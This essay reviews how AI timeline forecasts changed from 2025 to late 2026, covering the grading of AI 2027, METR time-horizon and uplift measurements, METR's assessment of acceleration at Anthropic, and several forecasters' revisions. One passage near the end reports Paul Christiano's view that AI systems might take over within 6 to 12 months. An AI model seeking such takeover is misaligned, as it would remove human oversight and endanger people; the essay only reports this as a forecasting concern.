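The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) applies a stricter test, because *AI 2027* described a faster path than its creators' median forecasts. For each measurable prediction, the group estimated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. In February 2026 it estimated that the overall pace was about 65% of the scenario's pace.

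Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower than in the scenario, which had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of the one predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Computing power grew mostly as predicted, except that the group thought no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5.

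The forecast for METR's time horizon could count as a success or a failure, depending on the comparison. The 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April model in which a Superhuman Coder arrives in March 2027, and at only 0.66 times the pace in the faulty graph that the group had shared at the launch. The first comparison is a better test of the model, but the second uses the pace that readers of the graph had been told to expect.

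The group judged most of the scenario's descriptions accurate. AI agents that could book a trip or order food came out in 2025, but few people used them, while coding agents became popular with programmers. One clear error was the size of the leading company's lead over its rivals, which the scenario put at three to nine months and the group estimated at no more than two.

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the group averaged within each category first, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the exact method. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group was grading its own work, but it based its headline figure on the method that gave lower scores and explained why.

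### Newman's objection

Steve Newman thought even 65% was too generous, because it came mostly from benchmarks and data centres. He considered uplift, or how much AI speeds up AI research, the most important part of the forecast, and the group had graded it at just 17%. Newman was right to focus on uplift, because in *AI 2027* it is what turns steady progress into an explosion.

Kokotajlo replied that the 17% was low mainly because the group had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research at the start of the scenario. METR's trial with experienced developers, which came out after the scenario, was one reason to lower that starting estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario has AI making research 1.10 times as fast at the start and 1.22 times as fast ten months later, while the real figure goes from 1.00 to 1.12. Both rise by 0.12, but measured from the scenario's starting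 point of 1.10, the real figure has risen by only 0.02, or 17% of the predicted rise.

Kokotajlo reads uplift as staying a fixed number of months behind the scenario. If the extra speed doubles every five months, starting at half the expected level delays any goal by five months, no matter how far off it is. If 17% were instead a lasting pace, the scenario's 21 months to automated coding would become more than ten years. Kokotajlo's reply is therefore convincing about the rate, but he concedes that the scenario began with AI already more useful than it was.

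He also pointed to revenue, which was still rising and was now ahead of the scenario. Newman had cited a grade of 80% for money, which averaged a good result for revenue and a poor one for valuation. Newman answered that revenue was huge for such a young technology but still small compared with what AI ought to earn if it were as capable as its benchmark scores imply.

### The second grading

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. The two gradings are not directly comparable, because the group dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. It also began to estimate uplift from public and in-house models separately. Uplift was still far behind the other measures.

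The largest error was now about public opinion. In the scenario, many more Americans named AI as an important problem, but the survey the group used showed no increase. The scenario also has China's government merging its companies' AI projects in mid-2026, but the group had seen no sign of this. The scenario was more accurate about the technology gap. It put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the measured gap was about seven months.

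Revenue has moved furthest ahead of the scenario. In *AI 2027*, the leading company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

### From a pace to a date

To turn a pace into a date, the group divides the time an event takes in the scenario by the pace. If the scenario starts at *t*₀ and reaches an event after *T* months, then at a pace *r* the event comes at

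$$t = t_0 + \frac{T}{r}$$

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and places automated coding around the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, automating coding would take about 32 months, until December 2027, and reaching superintelligence would take 51 months instead of about 33.

| Pace | Automated coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | end of 2027 |
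| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | end of 2029 |

Even the slowest pace in the table delays automated coding by only 15 months. Critics and defenders could both cite the first grading because progress at two-thirds of the scenario's speed is clearly behind schedule, but the schedule was so short that the dates are still close.

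The formula assumes that real progress stays at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace. The scenario accelerates because AI does more and more of the research, so this assumption would be reasonable if AI's contribution were slowed in proportion to everything else. Real progress will fall further behind the scenario if AI turns out to be less helpful than expected, but it can catch up if AI becomes helpful sooner.

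About ten months had passed by the first grading. At a 65% pace, the world had covered 6.5 of the 21 months, leaving 14.5. If it covered the rest at the scenario's full speed, automated coding would arrive in April 2027. If it covered the rest at 45% of that speed, automated coding would arrive in October 2028. Both cases have the same first ten months, so they would receive the same grade for 2025.

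The AI Futures Project made one correction itself, adjusting its model for the slower growth it expected in computing power and research staff in later years. The adjusted model put the period from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030, instead of between late 2027 and mid-2029.

By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had used a rough estimate by METR to calculate that AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. That put the speedup five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, it had been one of the measures furthest behind, so a forecast that extrapolated from its low grade would have been badly wrong.

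### What experts and superforecasters expected

Groups less focused on AI were usually too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts in particular risks to predict events in several fields. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters by more than the experts.

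The institute's newer panel also underestimated AI progress, even though it began in the summer of 2025, after the models of 2022 had given forecasters plenty of warning. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the panel, compares the panel's forecasts with the results. He had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted, and AI reached 40% a year early. Most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. They were right to expect little effect on economic growth and employment.

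Todd attributes his own errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow.

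The panel can't show whether its members moved their AGI dates later during 2025, as the Metaculus crowd did, because the Forecasting Research Institute had not asked them the same question about dates in the summer of 2025. It had asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 is the technology of a century. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants changed their answer by no more than one point.

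The panel's median dates for AGI, 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't makes both medians later and moves the experts' to the late 2050s.

The experts' forecasts of METR's time horizon are hard to reconcile. In late April 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend. But the median expert did not expect eight hours until 2030, so each doubling after 2026 would take almost three years. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, nearly the level the experts had forecast for December.

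## January to August 2026: forecasts begin to shorten again

On 29 January 2026, Wiblin recorded an explanation of why AGI forecasts had lengthened, but the written version, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, ends with a February note saying that experts were shortening their timelines again. They were reacting mainly to reliable coding agents, faster growth in METR's time horizon, and the revenue of AI companies.

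### Agents that could finish a job

In October 2025, Karpathy called AI agents "slop". In November he still wrote about 80% of his code by hand, but in December agents wrote 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He considered this the biggest change to his programming in two decades, though he warned that, like "sloppy junior developers", agents made subtle conceptual mistakes. In February he asked an agent in plain English for a video analysis dashboard, and it finished in 30 minutes what he said would have been a weekend project three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*.

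Wiblin gives most of the credit to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November. As far as he could tell, more data and computing power had made each step of a task less likely to go wrong, but nobody had solved continual learning or any of the other supposed obstacles. Suppose an agent has to get 100 steps right in a row and can't correct its mistakes. With a 2% chance of error at each step, it finishes 13% of its jobs. Halving the error rate raises this to 37%, and halving it again raises it to 61%. Programmers therefore start delegating work to the agent quite suddenly, even though it improves at a steady rate.

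The rush to use agents was therefore weak evidence that progress had accelerated. In the February note, Wiblin wrote that AI might only have crossed a threshold of usefulness, and that the new excitement was probably overdone, as the gloom in October had been.

Customers' spending on AI also rose, which is harder to dismiss as a change of mood. Rosenfeld's *A personal letter on transformative AI* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) at $9 billion in December 2025. By May it was $47 billion, according to Wiblin. He adds that the rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by 50% since December, although the world's supply of AI computing power was tripling every year. For forecasters, this spending was evidence that AI was doing useful work, and it also meant that AI companies could afford more chips for their next models.

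### The April update

Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which he posted on 2 April 2026. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, though the group had earlier given his previous median as mid-2032. Both moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier, which puts Kokotajlo's around mid-2029 and Lifland's around mid-2033.

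The group had switched to version 1.1 of METR's measurements, which showed faster growth than version 1.0. It had also added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which continued the fast growth that began in 2024. After also re-examining the older data, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

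A simplified calculation shows which of Kokotajlo's two changes mattered more. It starts from 1.5 hours, the longest 80% horizon in April, and assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| First doubling takes | Three-year horizon | One-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | July 2029 | April 2029 |
| 4 months | August 2028 | June 2028 |

The shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 10 or 11 months, and the lower requirement by only two or three. Most of the revision therefore came from a growth rate based on many models, and a small part from one impressive release.

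The group also cited Claude Code's annualised revenue, which had passed $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release. It added that if events continued at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028. Some company researchers whom the group respected also expected automated AI research even sooner than the group did, and said so both publicly and privately. The group gave this only a little weight, because many other researchers disagreed. But it reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt the date.

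### What changed Greenblatt's mind

That same month, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to about 26%. This reversed his August 2025 revision and returned his estimate to about the 25% he had given at the start of that year. But the end of 2028 was now 15 months closer, so he expected faster progress from then on than he had in early 2025. He gave a median of early 2031 for a slightly easier milestone, when a company would be better off firing all its AI research staff than going back to the AI of 2020.

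Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both performed well above his expectations. He did not think this alone was much reason to revise his forecasts, because some models are bound to be larger jumps than others. Then Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations too.

Greenblatt had also tested AI on two programming projects that he thought would take one person 3 to 30 years each. Working largely alone, it did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was poor. It could do this because the work was easy to check. AI can write its own tests for such a project and keep fixing the program until it passes, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked programming to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now put it at about 20 times. He also thought the time horizon on this kind of work was already growing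 superexponentially. When he disagreed with Kokotajlo in August, he had considered this unlikely to happen so soon.

AI did much worse when it needed good ideas. On a research task where it had to improve something people had already optimised, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly because it was bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue. Greenblatt thought AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks. Most AI research needs such judgement or expensive experiments, so an AI that was good at programming tasks with easily checked results would not directly automate it.

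A reader objected in the LessWrong comments on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that these projects are unusually easy to split up. A large team could finish them even if each person knew little about the project and worked on it for only a few days. On that view, the real time horizon might be days or a week, not months. Greenblatt mostly agreed, but replied that AI that could do a week's work on each piece of a divided project might still speed up research a great deal. The reader still thought that, on a conservative extrapolation, AI would outperform people on all remote projects in two to four years.

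### Losing the evidence against early dates

Wiblin quotes a March statement by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works on AI governance for the US government but was writing in a personal capacity. Christiano put current progress around the 90th percentile of the timelines he had held in 2019 and 2021, apparently meaning he had then given progress this fast only about a 10% chance. He thought a relatively fast takeoff might start very soon, and that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. He wrote that forecasters no longer had strong quantitative signs that transformative AI was not coming soon, and were "flying blind". Cotra had similarly written after Opus 4.6 that, for the first time, she saw no solid trend she could extrapolate to say the automation of AI research wouldn't happen soon.

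Both were describing the loss of evidence against early dates, not new evidence for them. In August 2025, Greenblatt could extend METR's graph and conclude that one-month tasks were probably four years away. Once METR's tasks became too easy for the best models, the graph could no longer support such a conclusion. Anyone who had relied on it should have given early dates more weight, but a test that is too easy doesn't show how close AI is to doing research.

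### Wiblin's one-year shift

By July, Wiblin's timeline had shortened by about a year, a change he thought was typical of people who followed AI closely. Useful agents had arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed, revenue had grown faster than almost anyone expected, and longer thinking had turned out to be cheaper than he feared. Anthropic also reported that AI was speeding up the company's work. Full automation of AI research in 2027, which would have shocked him in January, now seemed imaginable to him, and he found it plausible in 2028. The time horizon had grown about as fast as he expected, so it gave him no reason to change his forecast.

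Only AI's poor results on messy, open-ended work pushed Wiblin's forecast later. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which AI runs a vending machine business with $500 to start, the best models made about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier. The test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. Andon Labs also put an AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin could not tell whether AI was improving faster or slower at such work than at coding.

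He thought AGI might still take until the mid-2030s or longer, for four reasons:

- Nobody knows how many human skills AI needs before it can improve itself without help. It might have to match the most brilliant researchers, or it might manage with mediocre judgement if it is fast and works in many copies.
- Current training methods may be bad at teaching something essential, such as learning from a few examples or having original insights.
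- Training on tasks that a computer can check may do little for other kinds of work.
- A company that automated all its research might only double its rate of progress, because it would still need chips for experiments.

The last reason mostly affects how long takeoff lasts. The others could delay automated research itself by many years, and the evidence from 2026 did not rule any of them out.

Scott Alexander gave these possibilities a lot of weight even though he had helped to write *AI 2027*. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), he gave a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. On Astral Codex Ten, he gave a median of four years from that point to AI that is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields.

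### The August update

On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone, because the resulting forecasts depended too much on guesses about the horizon an Automated Coder would need and about superexponential growth.

Their preferred replacement was coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In the simplest version, the extra speed (the uplift minus one) doubles at regular intervals. If the uplift is *U*₀ today, has to reach *U* for an Automated Coder, and the extra speed doubles every *D* months, the wait is

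$$t = D\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{U_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Reaching that level would take a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

The required uplift matters much less than the required time horizon did. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, delays the forecast date by only three and a half months. But nobody knows today's uplift precisely. Kokotajlo took 1.04, from METR's second trial, as roughly the lowest plausible figure, while Anthropic employees reported an average of 4 in an April survey. With his other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 today would put the Automated Coder in May 2029, and an uplift of 4 would put it in September 2027.

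The growth rate came largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, but the group argued that a steady bias would not explain such a rise. A bigger problem is that the two surveys are hard to compare, because the first figure is a median among some of the company's heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean.

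For the third method, the AI Futures Project linked the leading company's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in that score. The forecasters guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. They assumed revenue was now growing five- to sevenfold a year, because they expected Anthropic's tenfold growth to slow soon. The method does not account for changes in profit margins or in how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

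All three methods gave similar dates, so the forecasts changed little. The table shows each person's overall forecast for the Automated Coder.

| | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's August median was about seven months earlier than his April one, and Lifland's was about five months earlier. The two sets of forecasts are not quite comparable, because the August ones assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, and the group had not been clear about this assumption before.

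Kokotajlo thought the agreement between the methods was some reason for more confidence, but it is a weak one because all three feed into the same model of how research and computing power grow. The forecasters admitted that they might have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before settling on his.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were also not converging as new evidence came in. Their medians were still more than two years apart. When a reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed this out, one of them replied that it was "increasingly causing me angst".

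### A trend or a few good models?

People who dismissed GPT-5 as a single noisy data point would have been inconsistent to treat Opus 4.6 as proof of acceleration. Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of five hours. By the release of Opus 4.6, the horizon would have reached 6.4 hours if it doubled every seven months, or 7.7 hours if it doubled every four. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, which was higher than both figures, but its wide confidence interval included them.

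Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, was another release that could have misled forecasters. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, it represented six months of progress in three months. Wiblin found that progress returned to its old rate over the next two months, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. He thought the most likely explanation was that Anthropic had trained a much larger model from scratch, which would produce a one-time jump. The AI Futures Project allowed for such a jump in August. Taken at face value, surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that the extra speed from AI was doubling every two months. The group recalculated as if Mythos had come out when the company's long-run trend predicted, and got a doubling time of three and a half months.

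GPT-5 was not the main reason for Greenblatt's 2025 revision, and in 2026 he likewise changed his forecast substantially only after several models had beaten his expectations. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters said OpenAI's Astra had not influenced their August forecast, because they had already assumed in their model that a stronger system would arrive every few months. Kokotajlo's cut in the required time horizon is the clearest example of a forecaster responding to a single model, and it had a small effect.

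The 2026 revisions therefore mostly pass the test, but they are not independent of one another. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt, Cotra and Wiblin all used METR's results, and most of them also relied on Anthropic's reports about its own staff. Kokotajlo based his estimate of current uplift partly on a private figure from Greenblatt. He also chose a longer doubling time than the surveys suggested, partly because Greenblatt and Lifland thought growth was slower.

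## November 2026: the AI 2027 authors return to 2027

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates by only a few months. On 10 November it made a much larger change in "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The main reason was a METR report, released five days earlier, on how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

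Between 12 August and 29 October, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's research from inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

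The team relied on the AECI score, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Until October 2025, the score of Anthropic's best models rose by about 15 points a year. Since then it has risen by about 29 points a year, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. METR estimated that the score was growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

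When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's older scores understated its earlier progress, in which case some of the acceleration is not real, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

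METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably contributed when it began in late 2025. One researcher told METR that he now tried more of his ideas because coding and running an experiment no longer took a day or two. Another sometimes gave agents ten ideas at once to build and test. But METR wrote that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

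Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other AI developers move faster. The benchmark trend is public, but METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, its evidence about training compute, and much of its evidence about AI's share are not. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff did not all agree.

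Anthropic supplied the data while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to look fast. Yet in its public risk report in August, it had made the more modest claim that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and admitted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. Whether the figure reaches two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace, if AI is plausibly the cause, as a warning threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought the company had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

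### From a doubled pace to a speedup of 1.7

To compare Anthropic with *AI 2027*, the forecasters needed the part of the acceleration that came from AI. If the company is progressing at *P* times its old pace, and AI accounts for a share *s* of the extra speed, then AI alone makes progress

$$A = 1 + s\,(P-1)$$

times as fast. With a *P* of 1.9 and an *s* of 80%, *A* is 1.72, in line with the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used. A *P* of exactly 2 gives 1.8 by this formula, or 1.74 if the causes multiply each other instead of adding up. The choice of method therefore matters little, but the two inputs matter a great deal.

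| Pace compared with the past | AI's share of the extra speed | Speedup from AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 80% | 1.24 |
| 1.4 (with all developers' models) | 80% | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.72 |
| 3 (METR's high figure) | 80% | 2.6 |

Lifland and colleagues then reproduced the rough course of *AI 2027* in their current model. In that version, AI speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 in about April 2027. Anthropic seemed to have reached that speedup by early November 2026, five months earlier.

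The scenario gives speedups only for algorithmic progress. In early 2026, AI lets its fictional company do in a week algorithmic work that would otherwise take a week and a half. Overall progress also depends on training compute, and a better algorithm helps only once the company has used it to train a model. If algorithms account for half of progress, that 1.5-fold speedup makes overall progress about 1.25 times as fast. On METR's low figure, AI was speeding up overall progress at Anthropic by no more than that in November, so events would be more than half a year behind the scenario instead of five months ahead.

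### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why a doubled pace is more remarkable than it sounds. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Her argument starts from the fact that better algorithms are only one source of progress. If they normally provide a share *w* of it and training compute provides the rest, then reaching *P* times the old pace through algorithms alone means improving them

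$$k = 1 + \frac{P-1}{w}$$

times as fast. For a doubled pace, *k* is 3 if algorithms provide half of progress and 2.5 if they provide two-thirds. This matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3, which she widened to between 2 and 3 because AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration.

In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive to make progress 2 to 3 times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers is growing no faster than before, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guessed that AI was now making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, but she stressed that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

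Anthropic's staff had reported about a 12-fold speedup in October, which fits her estimate surprisingly well. Kwa (2026), writing at METR in July, had derived a lower bound on the speedup from other data. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If each line was worth as much as before, all the standard economic models he tried implied that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and a lower bound of two is far below a tenfold speedup.

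Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But by her own argument, progress will slow down again if AI's help stays at its current level, because research keeps getting harder.

### The new dates

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates in the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November, all the forecasters who signed the update thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI development by a substantial amount. Kokotajlo's median is therefore at least a year earlier than it was in August. Eli Lifland's must be more than two years earlier, since in August he did not expect even an Automated Coder, an earlier milestone, until January 2030.

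They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the group's definition of AGI, before 2028. The lower end of that range is compatible with AGI arriving much later than automated research.

They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
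| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the extra speedup from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

They also cited a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which gives superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. Several of the methods ignore the extra speed that further automation would bring, so their dates may be too late. But the methods do not independently confirm one another, since most extend trends that begin with data from Anthropic.

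The earliest date in the table deserves the least trust. In the typical run that the forecasters kept, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the poor judgment that agents showed in Narayanan and Kapoor's August experiment. The forecast date also becomes later if the runs must match a second estimate, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May.

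Lifland and colleagues admitted that their model had not predicted a speedup this large. Even Kokotajlo's August version put the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. They offered some preliminary explanations but could not say with confidence what had gone wrong. They had published quickly because of the urgency and warned that the post might contain modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change its main conclusions. They also thought the self-reported speedups might be too high. 新智元 reports that they pointed out that a public graph supports the 1.9, while the 80% and the 1.7 depend much more on METR's reading of hidden evidence.

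Such a surprise should change a forecast more when the old model deserves less weight. Suppose a forecaster expected a speedup of about 1.2 and gave a 4% chance to 1.7 or more. She then reads METR's estimate as 1.7, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 1.24 and 2.6. If both distributions are normal on a logarithmic scale, her new estimate should be only about 1.3. If she decides that her old model was overconfident and doubles its spread, her new estimate should be about 1.5. She should accept the full 1.7 only if she gives her old model almost no weight or has other evidence for a speedup that large.

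Mowshowitz (2026) recalled in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He was surprised that so many people were surprised, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was accelerating their work.

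### Others who moved in November

According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Todd's calculation is much the same as one of the AI Futures Project's, so it adds little to theirs.

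Paul Christiano gave three days of talks on the state of AI and recorded an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon and thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. In March, he had considered timelines of one to four years consistent with the trends. The new statement is about a danger that might arrive within a year and does not give a median date for AGI.

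Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, whereas in December 2025 he had put AGI one or two decades away. His earlier argument was about learning on the job, which METR's report says little about. If Patel now thinks automated research will solve that problem quickly, his view is close to the reply the *AI 2027* team gave him in the summer of 2025.

Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if there was still nothing close to one by the end of 2028 and nobody had slowed down. He agreed with the direction of the revisions but worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default expectation. He also thought many were making changes they should have made months earlier.

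On 19 November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) covered the story for Nextgov, a news site about technology in the US government, with a headline that superintelligence might arrive "as soon as next year", which is only the early end of the forecast. In December, the Metaculus median for general AI was still April 2030, while Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had given dates closer to the group's.

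### Is the acceleration new?

METR could be right that Anthropic's scores were rising faster but wrong about the cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist pointed out that progress among the best models had sped up once before. Its pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, but that change came from OpenAI, which had just introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, so each company had sped up only once. Anthropic's speedup might be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than OpenAI's, and nobody had credited OpenAI's speedup to coding agents.

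This explanation accounts for the timing and for METR's lower figure when it included other developers. It is also consistent with METR's view that something other than AI helped start the acceleration. It is weaker at explaining why the fast pace has continued. METR attributed that mostly to AI, based on evidence that Anthropic removed. If nostalgebraist is right, the higher pace might last for a while, but there is no reason to expect another doubling.

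In *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in several ways with an AI model's help. A single jump with Claude Mythos could not explain the scores, but a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as steep as before fitted quite well. At METR's 80% share, a pace of 1.63 implies a speedup from AI of about 1.5, and the jump should not be extrapolated. Outsiders can't test the unreleased models, which Mowshowitz noted are the ones that rule out a single jump with an otherwise unchanged pace.

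Results on benchmarks may not translate into research, either. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considered METR's finding significant but noted, as METR did, that most of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers. METR's own time horizon data show less sign that the pace recently doubled. The doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported later in November was only slightly shorter than the roughly four months that forecasters had used since the spring. This does not contradict the finding about Anthropic, because a single rate could hide a recent change and the data come from many companies' models. But anyone relying on a doubled pace should expect to see it in the time horizon within a year.

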